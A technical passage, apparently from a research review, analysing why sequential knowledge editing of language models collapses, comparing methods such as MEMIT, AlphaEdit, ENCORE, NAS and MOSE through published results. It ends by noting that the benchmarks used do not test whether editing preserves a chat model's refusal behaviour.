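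Lower confidence does not explain why early stopping helps in long sequences of edits. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2025) proposes another remedy, Learn To Inference (LTI), which adds constraints to the search so that the model learns to reason with the new fact. In the peer-reviewed version of their study, Gupta and colleagues combined LTI with MEMIT. The probability of edited facts on Llama-3-8B fell to 0.29, lower than with early stopping, but the overall score after 10,000 edits was only 50.7.

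Early stopping more likely helps by shortening the residual. A search that stops sooner usually leaves the target value closer to the current output, so the weights need to change less. With early stopping and no penalty, the norm of Llama-3-8B's edited layers still rose to about three times its original value, compared with more than ten times under standard MEMIT. Early stopping is therefore partly an indirect form of norm control.

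### The ablation after 10,000 edits

Gupta and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together by writing 10,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The first version of the paper gives these results:

| Llama-3-8B | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 373 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 561 |
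| With the penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 71.9 | 367 |
| With both (ENCORE) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 73.7 | 524 |

The penalty accounts for most of the rise in the overall score. This is the best evidence from ENCORE that limiting the weight change prevents collapse, since the penalty does not change the procedure for finding target values. The targets themselves can still differ, because the editor finds them by running the model, which is less damaged when the penalty is used.

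With the penalty alone, however, generation entropy (the measure of fluency described earlier) stayed near the level of the collapsed MEMIT model. The text was therefore probably still repetitive, even though the model usually preferred the correct one of two answers. If the penalty held the norm down in this run as it did in ENCORE, a model can lose fluency without much norm growth. Early stopping improved fluency far more, but the size of that improvement is uncertain because the peer-reviewed version gives an entropy of 467 for early stopping instead of 561. It also gives an overall score of 62.2 instead of 57.2.

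The ranking also depends on the model. In the peer-reviewed results for Llama-2-7B, early stopping alone scored 77.4, the penalty alone 73.6 and the two together 74.0, compared with 67.9 for MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT had not collapsed, the combination raised the score only from 74.2 to 75.3. The penalty is therefore most useful where MEMIT fails completely, and it can slightly reduce the score where early stopping is enough.

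One result counts against the penalty being sufficient. When Gupta and colleagues combined it with LTI, Llama-3-8B scored 50.3 overall, with efficacy and neighbourhood scores both near 51. They don't report the norm for this run, so we can't tell whether the penalty failed to control the norm or the model failed even with the norm controlled.

The tests of general ability, run every 1,000 edits, covered six tasks, including MMLU and sentiment classification. On Llama-2-7B, the penalty gave most of the improvement. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit preserved general ability better than MEMIT with the penalty alone, and only the penalty and early stopping together kept performance close to the unedited model's.

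These tests can detect a collapse, but they are too small to reliably detect a modest decline. Each task had only 100 questions, so at an accuracy of 70% the standard error is 4.6 percentage points for one task and about 1.9 for the average of six. A real loss of three or four points could be indistinguishable from sampling error. One of the entailment tasks (in which the model judges whether a claim follows from a passage) also has reversed answers in its worked examples. In the prompt, the claim that the Dalai Lama "has been living in exile since 10,000" is labeled true, and a claim that its passage directly supports is labeled false.

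The title of the first version, which describes editing "without Model Degradation", overstates the result. ENCORE's neighbourhood score was 60.1, compared with about 90 for the unedited model, so many related facts had changed even though the general tests showed little loss.

The penalty also has a cost when MEMIT is working well. After 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
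|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.3 | 48.9 |
| With the penalty | 90.4 | 84.6 | 49.1 |
| ENCORE | 93.2 | 86.2 | 49.8 |

Here MEMIT wrote more of the facts than ENCORE and was only slightly worse at preserving other answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. A heavy enough penalty would prevent all damage to the model, but also all edits.

### Why the penalty fails with EMMET

Gupta and colleagues also added the penalty to EMMET, which requires edits to hold exactly, and tested it on Llama-2-7B. They report the setting with the best editing scores and the one with the best general ability:

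| Llama-2-7B | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 93.9 | 87.3 | 58.1 | 76.3 |
| Penalty weight 20 | 94.2 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 74.1 |
| Penalty weight 100 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 53.7 | 72.6 |

General ability was worse with a penalty weight of 20 than without the penalty, and about the same with a weight of 100. Gupta and colleagues leave the theoretical reason open, but EMMET's requirement that edits match their target values exactly suggests one. Under a penalty, MEMIT's update can shrink by falling short of the target value. EMMET's update must still supply nearly the whole residual, so it can shrink only by changing direction, and the new direction disturbs ordinary keys more.

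Suppose that ordinary keys have an average squared component of 1 along a first direction and 0.01 along a second, and that the edit has to raise a single output by 1 for the key (1, 1). Without a penalty, the exact update is about (0.01, 0.99), which lies mostly along the second direction, where ordinary keys have small components. This update has a norm of 0.99 and changes ordinary outputs by an average squared amount of about 0.01. The smallest exact update, (0.5, 0.5), has a norm of only 0.71, but the average squared change in ordinary outputs is 0.25, about 25 times as much.

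EMMET's lower neighbourhood scores fit this explanation. The failure also suggests that smaller weight changes don't protect a model if they worsen its ordinary outputs. But we don't have norm measurements for these runs, so we can't be sure that the penalty reduced growth.

### AlphaEdit's own penalty

AlphaEdit already includes a penalty of the same kind, which contributes the identity matrix $I$ in its update rule. Liu and colleagues give the penalty's default weight as 10 in *Rethinking*, close to the 10 to 20 that ENCORE uses on CounterFact. Even so, AlphaEdit doubled the norm of Llama-3-8B's edited matrices over 10,000 edits. The penalty applies to each step separately, so many small steps can still add up to a large change.

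When Gupta and colleagues removed this penalty, the norm grew so fast that its value overflowed after about 300 edits. After 10,000 edits, every editing score was zero on both Llama models. Llama-2-7B produced only the marker for an unknown token, and Llama-3-8B repeated an exclamation mark. They take this as evidence that controlling norm growth is essential for long sequences of edits.

The experiment supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. Without the penalty, the formula has to invert $(K_pK_p^{\top} + KK^{\top})P$. The projection $P$ maps some directions to zero, so this matrix does too and therefore has no inverse. In practice, rounding errors make the computation divide by numbers close to zero, much like the fault in the original ROME code. The sudden explosion shows that the formula needs the identity term, but it provides little evidence about whether a gradual doubling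 of the norm harms a model.

Overflow may also explain the zeros. A broken model normally scores near 50 on CounterFact, but if its probabilities are undefined, every comparison between two answers counts as a failure. The generation entropy reported for Llama-3-8B in this run, 561, is harder to explain, because text that repeats one symbol should have an entropy near zero. This is another reason to treat the entropy figures with caution.

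### Condition number and limits applied after each update

Other editors compute an ordinary update first and then remove or shrink part of it. One of them, PRUNE, aims to control the condition number, which is the largest singular value of a matrix divided by its smallest non-zero one:

$$\kappa(W) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}} .$$

The condition number of a matrix measures how unequally the matrix stretches different directions. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and leaves the second unchanged has a condition number of 10. It maps the input (0, 1) to the output (0, 1). Changing the input by 10%, to (0.1, 1), changes the output by 100%, to (1, 1). When the condition number is high, small errors in the input can therefore cause large errors in the output.

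Multiplying a matrix by a constant changes its norm but not its condition number. In practice, edits tend to raise both, because they add large components in a few directions. PRUNE counters this by shrinking the largest singular values of the accumulated update.

In *Rethinking*, Liu and colleagues describe three related methods. RECT sets the smallest entries of an update to zero. AdaEdit discards the parts of an update that have small singular values. SPHERE removes the part of an update that lies along the main directions of the original weights, so that those directions stay intact.

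RECT and PRUNE did little to extend MEMIT's life in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. The table gives overall CounterFact scores on Llama-3-8B for three batch sizes:

| Facts per update | MEMIT | RECT | PRUNE | AlphaEdit | ENCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 73.3 |
| 100 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 62.0 | 73.7 |
| 1,000 | 63.6 | 57.6 | 56.1 | 78.0 | 74.2 |

ENCORE's score hardly depends on the batch size, so its restriction seems to keep working when the model receives more updates. With batches of 1,000, however, AlphaEdit scored higher. Gupta and colleagues did not test ENCORE with one fact per update, where a restriction on individual steps is most likely to fail.

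PRUNE worked much better with early stopping, possibly because shorter target values left it with less to correct. With batches of 100 on Llama-3-8B, the combination scored 78.2, higher than ENCORE. Adding the Frobenius penalty lowered the score to 71.4, so a strong result on this model did not require an explicit penalty on the size of the weight change.

Liu and colleagues applied all four methods to the version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits. They wrote CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and varied the strength of each method from zero, which leaves the update unchanged, to one, which removes it. The methods delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits, whereas an editor that protects the keys of earlier edits lasted for thousands. Adding the four methods to that editor also produced only small gains.

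These methods don't keep the norm from growing, because each treats one update at a time. None of them makes an update larger, but successive updates can still add up, so the worst-case growth rate is the same as for the underlying editor. Their failure is therefore not evidence against norm growth as a cause of collapse.

The result for SPHERE is less certain than the other three because *Rethinking* describes the method in two conflicting ways. In the main text, SPHERE keeps updates out of the core directions of the weights, but in the appendix, its projection first removes directions with small singular values, which would push the update towards the core. In Zhang and colleagues' random-change experiment, changes along the leading directions did the most harm, so the appendix's version could lose much of SPHERE's benefit.

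Slides from the engineering company Bosch (2026) go further and argue that modifying an update after it is computed can itself cause drift. In their argument, a correct step gives the same result as editing all the facts at once, so trimming it leaves the weight matrix away from that result. The slides conclude that such restrictions are largely unnecessary once an editing method accounts properly for earlier edits.

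### Rotating the matrix instead of adding to it

All the editors so far add something to the weight matrix. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiply it by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ instead. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, which means that $Q^{\top}Q = I$. The norm therefore cannot change:

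$$\|QW\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W^{\top}Q^{\top}QW) = \operatorname{tr}(W^{\top}W) = \|W\|_F^2 .$$

The singular values stay the same too, and with them the condition number.

To find $Q$, MOSE minimizes the same two errors as MEMIT, for ordinary keys and for new facts, but searches only over orthogonal matrices. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. MOSE puts the current outputs in the columns of a matrix $A$ and the desired outputs in the columns of $B$, and weights the columns for ordinary keys by $\sqrt{\lambda}$. If the singular value decomposition of $BA^{\top}$ is $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the best choice is $Q = UV^{\top}$.

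The restriction also limits what an edit can achieve. If the current output is (3, 6) and the target is (5, 7), a rotation can turn the output to point in the right direction but can't change its length of 6.7, so the closest it can come is about (3.9, 5.5). A ROME update changes the outputs for keys that overlap with the edited key, whereas a rotation changes any output that has a component in the rotated directions, even if its key doesn't overlap with the edited key.

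Xu and colleagues made 4,000 sequential edits with MOSE and six other editors. Reliability corresponds to efficacy, and locality to specificity. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RECT | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| EMMET | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| PRUNE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
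| MOSE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The results show that an editor can successfully write thousands of facts without increasing the norm. They are weaker evidence that constant norms prevented the model from collapsing, because MOSE also chooses a layer for each fact and edits that layer and its two neighbours, while the other editors use fixed layers. In a separate comparison, MOSE did worst when it was restricted to the fixed layer that ROME uses. Xu and colleagues did not test an additive editor that chose layers in the same way, so we can't tell how much of MOSE's advantage comes from rotation.

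The scores for the other editors also conflict with earlier results. PRUNE kept 79% of its edits here after 4,000 updates, but in the tests by Gupta and colleagues its score was at chance after 100 updates of 100 facts each. AlphaEdit collapsed on Llama-3-8B within 4,000 single-fact edits in the norm-anchor paper. Differences in settings or scoring may explain these conflicts, but the size of MOSE's lead is uncertain until another group repeats the comparison.

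To illustrate the benefit of rotation, Xu and colleagues also multiplied the weight matrix repeatedly by random orthogonal matrices. The norm and the condition number stayed constant, because multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves both. But keeping them constant is not enough to keep a model working, since a random rotation would send the layer's outputs in arbitrary directions and almost certainly ruin what the layer had learned. For a large matrix, the drift would be about 141% of the original norm, even though the norm ratio would be exactly one.

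MOSE's results suggest that editing does some damage even when the norm doesn't grow. Its locality was 0.90 on CounterFact and 0.69 on ConceptEdit, a dataset of edits to concepts. If locality compares answers before and after editing, as the paper's definition implies, about a tenth of the unrelated answers changed on CounterFact and nearly a third on ConceptEdit. Norm growth cannot have caused these changes, because the norms of the edited matrices stayed the same.

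## Experiments that change the target values or account for earlier edits

If longer target values drive norm growth, an editor can stop the growth by controlling those values before it computes any weight update. The norm-anchor paper gives every target value the same length, and *Rethinking* takes all target values from the unedited model. *More Edits, More Stable* examines a related method that rescales gradients. These changes keep models working much longer, but they can also reduce the interference between edits, so their success alone doesn't show that norm growth causes collapse.

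### Norm-Anchor Scaling

Liu and colleagues call their method Norm-Anchor Scaling (NAS). Before any editing, they run the usual search for a target value on 1,000 random facts, each time on the unedited model. The root-mean-square length of the results becomes the anchor $\tau$, which is about 5.3 for Llama-3-8B and 63 for GPT-J. During editing, the editor searches for each target value as before, and NAS then rescales the result:

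$$v_* \leftarrow \tau\,\frac{v_*}{\|v_*\|} .$$

If the search returns (30, 40), which has length 50, and the anchor is 5, the editor writes (3, 4), which points in the same direction. NAS also lengthens any target value shorter than the anchor.

This breaks the feedback loop described earlier, because old values lengthen with the matrix only until they match the anchor on average. With $C$ set to the identity and the fitted line for old values, the expected squared norm after $n$ edits is

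$$\mathbb{E}\|W_n\|_F^2 \approx \beta + r^n\left(\|W_0\|_F^2 - \beta\right), \qquad r = 1 - \kappa s_{\text{old}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\tau^2 - b_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{old}}} .$$

The measured values of $r$ lay between zero and one, so the squared norm approaches the finite limit $\beta$. If $r$ were 0.999, about 37% of the original gap to the limit would remain after 1,000 edits and less than 1% after 5,000. The limit can be higher than the original squared norm.

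The finite limit depends on the fitted line continuing to hold. Even if it doesn't, each edit adds at most $\tau^2/\|k\|^2$ to the squared norm, by the earlier formula for one edit. If the keys' length stays steady, the norm can therefore grow at most with the square root of the number of edits, which rules out exponential growth.

NAS fixes the length of the target value but not the size of the update. An edit can change an output's direction without increasing its length, as in the earlier example with the target (6, 3), so a model edited with NAS can still drift and lose other facts.

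### Twenty thousand edits, one at a time

Liu and colleagues wrote all 20,877 CounterFact facts in their stream one at a time, and did the same with 19,086 zsRE facts. Their headline results for "NAS" come from AlphaEdit with NAS added. The natural comparison is therefore with ordinary AlphaEdit:

| Model | Editor | CounterFact efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall | zsRE efficacy | zsRE specificity |
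|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit + NAS | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 77.2 | 93.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 62.7 | 54.6 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 86.1 | 21.8 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit + NAS | 98.7 | 90.7 | 60.8 | 79.7 | 92.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 58.4 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 97.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit + NAS | 90.4 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 70.0 | 96.8 | 42.5 |

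NAS makes a large difference where AlphaEdit collapses. On Qwen2.5-7B, where AlphaEdit does not collapse at any point in the edit stream, NAS raises the overall CounterFact score by only about one point and lowers the paraphrase score. This pattern is consistent with NAS mainly preventing collapse rather than improving ordinary edits.

Models edited with NAS also kept much of their general ability. Editors without NAS reduced Llama-3-8B's GLUE scores to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. With AlphaEdit and NAS, most scores stayed stable to the end, but the score for detecting paraphrases declined noticeably.

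Related facts fared worse. Llama-3-8B's neighbourhood score fell from 89.8 before editing to 60.4 at the end, and GPT-J's fell from 83.7 to 60.8. There was no sudden collapse over these streams, but the drops in neighbourhood score contradict Liu and colleagues' statement that NAS shows no clear degradation.

They also report that NAS raises average editing success from 51.9% to 89.3%, a relative gain of 72%. They measured both versions of each editor at the point where the version without NAS had just collapsed, so the comparison shows the benefit of avoiding collapse, not the gain to expect earlier in a run.

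### Why MEMIT still collapses

NAS can be added to any editor that searches for target values. Liu and colleagues tested it with four editors and recorded their collapse points, using the same threshold of 60 as before:

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with NAS | GPT-J | GPT-J with NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
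| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | None found | 17,000 | None found |

For AlphaEdit with NAS on Llama-3-8B, the paper gives a collapse point beyond 21,000 edits. The stream contains 20,877 edits, so the model had not collapsed by the end of the stream.

MEMIT with NAS still collapses, even though NAS suppresses explosive norm growth. On Llama-3-8B, its score fell from 90.6 at 300 edits to 80.3 at 1,000, and to 60 or below by 1,500. Collapse, at least as measured by this score, can therefore happen without explosive norm growth.

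The paper does not explain the remaining collapse, but interference is a likely cause. MEMIT has neither AlphaEdit's projection nor its protection for earlier edits, so MEMIT's updates can keep changing other outputs even when the target values have a fixed length.

Comparing MEMIT and AlphaEdit, each with and without NAS, gives a rough idea of how much each change contributes. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT lasts 3.75 times as long when NAS is added, while AlphaEdit without NAS lasts ten times as long as MEMIT alone. On GPT-J, the factors are 2 and about 10.6. AlphaEdit's protection therefore helps more than fixing the target length does. But neither comparison isolates one cause, since AlphaEdit's protection also slows norm growth and NAS also shortens many residuals.

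Another possible reason is that the mathematical limit applies to edits that hold exactly in a single matrix. MEMIT spreads an approximate edit over several layers, so changes in earlier layers can alter the keys that reach later ones.

NAS also helps to interpret the reordering experiment described earlier, in which putting the facts with the largest updates first made MEMIT collapse sooner. With NAS, the scores after 300 edits were nearly the same in all three orders:

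| MEMIT on Llama-3-8B | Default order | Smallest first | Largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without NAS, 300 edits | 85.9 | 84.9 | 51.5 |
| With NAS, 300 edits | 90.6 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| With NAS, 1,000 edits | 80.3 | 79.0 | 68.6 |

The facts did not change, so the early harm from editing them must have come mainly from the length of the target values. By 1,000 edits, however, starting with the largest updates again led to a lower score, so fixing the length did not remove all the harm.

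### Does NAS weaken individual edits?

An editor could preserve a model simply by writing each fact too weakly. To check for this, Liu and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, starting from the unedited model each time. NAS raised the overall score slightly, from 88.5 to 89.2 for MEMIT and from 88.0 to 89.4 for AlphaEdit.

Any weakening of single edits was small, even for the quarter of the facts whose target values NAS shortened most. For these facts, MEMIT's paraphrase score fell from 90.8 to 88.0 and its overall score from 93.0 to 91.8, while AlphaEdit's overall score rose from 91.0 to 91.3.

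This check covers only mild rescaling, because the anchor comes from the same unedited model, where most target values already have about that length. Late in a sequence, the search may return much longer vectors, which NAS would shorten far more. The efficacy of 98.0 after the full CounterFact stream is better evidence for those edits, because it would be hard to reach if later edits were too weak.

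### Sequential edits that match a single batch

In *Rethinking*, Liu and colleagues keep a running record from which an editor can recompute the joint solution for all edits so far. For MEMIT, the record consists of two matrices:

$$A_t = \lambda C + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad B_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i k_i^{\top} .$$

The first accumulates keys, and the second accumulates each residual multiplied by its key. When a new fact arrives, the editor finds its key and residual by running the unedited model, adds one term to each sum, and sets the weights to

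$$W_t = W_0 + B_t A_t^{-1} .$$

This is the matrix that MEMIT would produce if it wrote all $t$ facts in one batch. Because neither matrix gets larger as edits accumulate, the editor doesn't need to store the individual keys and residuals.

The same result can be reached by updating the current weights:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + (v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}A_t^{-1} .$$

This looks like an ordinary update that protects earlier keys, except that the target value $v_t$ comes from the unedited model. Using the unedited model prevents the unlimited growth that comes from moving targets, as the one-number example showed.

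Liu and colleagues derived similar rules for EMMET and AlphaEdit. BetaEdit, another sequential editor, also builds on an analysis of the accumulated change $W_t - W_0$. According to *Rethinking*, that analysis compares the size of the change with and without protection for earlier edits but does not describe how the norm itself evolves in each case.

The equivalence is exact in theory, but rounding errors matter over thousands of updates. The fastest version updates both the inverse of $A_t$ and the weights from their previous values. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, its success rate was 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for a single batch. Recomputing the inverse at each step raised the rate to 88.2%. The editor matched the batch only when it also recomputed the weights from $W_0$ each time.

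The reported speed advantage is for the fastest version, which took 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, compared with 16 hours for ordinary MEMIT. The version that matches the batch would lose much of this advantage because it has to invert a large matrix for each layer at every step.

### Growth without collapse in Qwen3-8B

The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT provides the clearest measurements of a norm that grows while the model keeps working. Results for zsRE show the same pattern as the CounterFact figures given earlier for Qwen3-8B:

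| Edits | CounterFact success | Paraphrase | Locality | MMLU | Layer 4 norm | zsRE success | zsRE locality | MMLU after zsRE edits | Layer 4 norm, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 170 | 94.8 | 38.2 | 73.5 | 168 |
| 4,000 | 96.1 | 52.6 | 10.1 | 72.0 | 188 | 93.6 | 37.6 | 75.5 | 183 |
| 7,000 | 94.2 | 50.5 | 9.4 | 72.5 | 202 | 91.9 | 37.3 | 73.5 | 196 |
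| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 212 | 90.9 | 37.2 | 70.5 | 208 |

The norm of layer 4 rose by about a quarter on both datasets, but success fell by 7.5 points on CounterFact and 3.9 on zsRE. Norm growth alone therefore does not predict the size of the drop.

Editing the same 10,000 CounterFact facts in a single batch gives exactly the same three editing scores, so editing in sequence does not cause the 7.5-point fall either. The fall more likely occurs because fitting more facts into the same matrices requires more compromise among their target values.

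The drop in MMLU score is too small to show a loss of general ability. All the reported ability scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each test used 200 questions. If so, the two-point drop after the CounterFact edits is a difference of four questions and is smaller than the standard error of a single score (about three points).

The matrix may have moved further than these figures suggest. If the change between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits was orthogonal to the matrix at 1,000 edits, the change had a norm of about 127, or 75% of the matrix's norm at 1,000 edits. The table also omits the unedited model's norm, so growth over the whole run may exceed 25%. The example shows that a model can tolerate moderate norm growth, and perhaps considerable drift, but not that it could tolerate a tenfold increase in the norm.

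Most of the shortfall in the CounterFact locality scores probably comes from the test. In the same paper, GRACE, an editor that leaves the original weights unchanged, has a locality of 21.6 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 12.0 on GPT-J. If the test compared answers before and after editing, such an editor should score much higher. The scores seem to depend on how often the unedited model gives the dataset's answer as its top prediction.

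For Qwen3-8B, we have no locality score from before editing, so we can't tell how much damage the first 1,000 edits did. The score later fell from 11.3 to 8.8, so the model lost about a fifth of the answers it still got right at 1,000 edits. Later edits evidently still caused some interference with related facts, even though the model was far from collapse.

### Layers that affect one another

The equivalence with a batch holds only if each fact's key and residual stay fixed. They stay fixed for one edited layer, or for several layers that each have their own target, as in the main experiments. In standard MEMIT, an edit to layer 4 changes the keys that reach layer 5, so the record for layer 5 gradually becomes outdated.

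Liu and colleagues tested this case by writing 10,000 facts into Qwen3-8B with MEMIT's usual way of spreading edits over layers:

| Method | CounterFact success | CounterFact locality | zsRE success | zsRE locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single batch | 92.1 | 8.5 | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Sequential, targets from the unedited model | 89.7 | 9.0 | 88.8 | 37.4 |
| Sequential, targets from the current model | 93.8 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 37.8 |

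Targets from the unedited model gave slightly lower success than the batch, as one would expect from outdated targets. Targets from the current model worked better, probably because they corrected for changes in earlier layers.

Moving targets did not cause collapse here, where the editor kept a record of all earlier edits and recomputed the weights from $W_0$, so they may be harmful mainly when nothing prevents each change from adding to the previous ones. The paper does not report the norms for these runs, so we can't tell whether moving targets made the matrices larger.

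### Lifelong normalization

*More Edits, More Stable* studies editors that do not search for a target value. Two of them, UltraEdit and RLEdit, compute a value gradient, which shows how a small change in the matrix's output would affect the error on the new fact. They then normalize the gradients using statistics from all edits so far, a step the paper calls lifelong normalization.

The editor keeps a running mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of the gradient. For each new fact, it computes

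$$\tilde v = \frac{v - m}{\sigma} ,$$

where the subtraction and division apply to each entry separately. It then solves a least-squares problem with a penalty on the size of the weight change, using the normalized gradients to set the desired changes in output. RLEdit passes the normalized vectors through a small auxiliary network first.

Normalization can affect both suspected causes of collapse. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the gradients at a typical size, much as NAS does for target values, even if damage to the model makes the raw gradients larger. Subtracting the mean removes the shared direction that keeps successive updates from cancelling out.

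The paper proves that, under its assumptions, each update has a bounded expected size and updates for unrelated facts become nearly orthogonal. This slows growth but does not give the total norm a finite limit, because orthogonal updates still add up.

Orthogonal updates can also interfere with each other. Suppose one update adds (1, 0) to the output for a key and a later one adds (0, 1) for the same key. The updates are orthogonal because they change different entries of the output, but the second still changes the output that the first produced.

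The proof assumes that the true mean and spread of the gradients change less and less as editing continues, which is hard to test. As evidence, the paper shows that the running estimates settle down. But running averages respond less to each new batch as data accumulates, so they would tend to settle even if the true values kept changing.

Removing normalization has a striking effect, which the conference abstract describes as an immediate performance collapse. The scores for about 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B suggest something else. The edits came from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to the Wikidata knowledge base, and the full editor was StableEdit, which adds a warm-up period and a more thorough normalization to UltraEdit:

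| Mistral-7B | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 39.14 | 38.21 | 41.62 |
| StableEdit | 78.90 | 72.57 | 47.36 |
| StableEdit without normalization | 39.13 | 38.18 | 41.61 |

Without normalization, the edited model's scores are almost identical to those of the unedited model. The editor failed to write the facts but did not damage the model. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing normalization made the updates much smaller, probably because the raw gradients were too small for a step size chosen for normalized ones. Showing that normalization prevents norm growth would require increasing the step size until the editor could write facts without normalization, and then measuring the norm.

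The evidence that normalization reduces a shared direction is better. On GPT-J, successive updates from UltraEdit and StableEdit were nearly orthogonal with normalization but not without it. Early edits also made later ones more successful, apparently because they improved the running statistics. This suggests that additional edits don't always make the model worse.

The main experiments wrote 100 facts per update, so they do not show how well the method works when facts are written one at a time. Results for RLEdit with one fact per update conflict. *Rethinking* reports zero success on zsRE after 6,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whereas the norm-anchor paper reports 81.6% after 19,086 edits to Llama-3-8B. The different model versions may contribute to this large gap, but neither paper explains it.

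### Norm growth or interference?

NAS was meant to stop norm growth without removing the overlap between keys. It nearly does this, but it also limits the length of residuals, which reduces the damage each overlap can do. An improvement under NAS could therefore come from limiting norm growth or from making overlap less harmful.

AlphaEdit's score appears to depend less on batch size with NAS, which suggests that longer target values account for much of the damage from repeated updates. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit with NAS had an overall score of 80.5 when it wrote one fact at a time and 82.0 when it wrote 500 per update, so making 500 times as many updates seems to do little harm on this dataset once the target length is fixed. In the *Lifelong* tests without NAS, AlphaEdit's score ranged from 54.4 with batches of 10 to 78.0 with batches of 1,000.

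The exact size of the matrix may matter less. Liu and colleagues varied the anchor from 4.64 to 5.95, which by their formula could raise the limit on the norm by up to 28%, but AlphaEdit's score after 4,000 edits stayed between 83.0 and 83.9. Experiments with much larger anchors would test how much growth a model can tolerate, but the larger anchors would also lengthen the residuals.

Interference explains the remaining damage better than norm growth does. Neighbourhood scores fall by a third on Llama-3-8B even when AlphaEdit and NAS together prevent collapse, and NAS delays MEMIT's collapse without preventing it. Faster norm growth could still make the interference worse, which would explain the delay.

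In a test on WikiBigEdit, Liu and colleagues added NAS to ENCORE and to LyapLock, an editor that limits the accumulated loss of the model's original knowledge. They made 32,541 edits one at a time and averaged success, generalization and locality:

| Editor | Without NAS | With NAS |
|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 3.8 | 63.5 |
| LyapLock | 49.0 | 60.5 |

ENCORE collapsed at around 25,000 edits, which fits the earlier point that small changes can add up even when each one is penalized. LyapLock was still working at the end without NAS, so limiting accumulated damage to outputs may protect a model better than limiting each weight change. NAS improved both editors, but the paper does not report their weight norms, so it is unclear whether LyapLock kept working with a larger weight matrix than ENCORE had when it collapsed.

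## Tests of refusal and other safety behaviour

The experiments on norm control measure an edited model's factual knowledge and general ability. Safety training also teaches chat models behaviour such as declining harmful requests. An editing method could leave a model's general ability intact and still weaken its refusal, or make the model refuse harmless requests too. There is little direct evidence on this, so the argument relies largely on studies of how refusal works and of other ways to change a model's weights.

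### What the norm-control studies measured

The ability tests used for ENCORE, NAS and batch-equivalent editing contain no harmful requests, so they don't measure refusal. Gupta and colleagues tested ENCORE, which penalizes the size of each weight change, on MMLU and five language tasks, such as judging a sentence's sentiment or grammar. Liu and colleagues used almost the same tasks for NAS, which fixes the length of the target values. The ability scores given earlier for batch-equivalent editing, which takes its target values from the unedited model, also come from tests such as MMLU and SST-2.

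Good scores on capability benchmarks such as MMLU don't imply intact refusal. MMLU questions call for an answer, so a model that never refused anything would lose no points for it. Among the edited models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J could not have shown a loss of refusal because they never had safety training.

### General ability in edited base and chat models

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of editors, included safety tests. Li, Liu and colleagues edited the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, as well as GPT-2 XL and six Pythia models. They wrote CounterFact facts one at a time and tested the models after various numbers of edits, mostly between 1 and 1,000. The editors included ROME, MEMIT, PMET (a related locate-and-edit method), KN (which changes individual neurons) and MEND (which uses a small trained network to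 produce the weight changes).

General ability held up for the first 20 edits in most cases, then fell quickly with some editors. These are the MMLU scores, with a dash where there is no result:

| Model | Editor | Unedited | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ROME | 45.9 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 |
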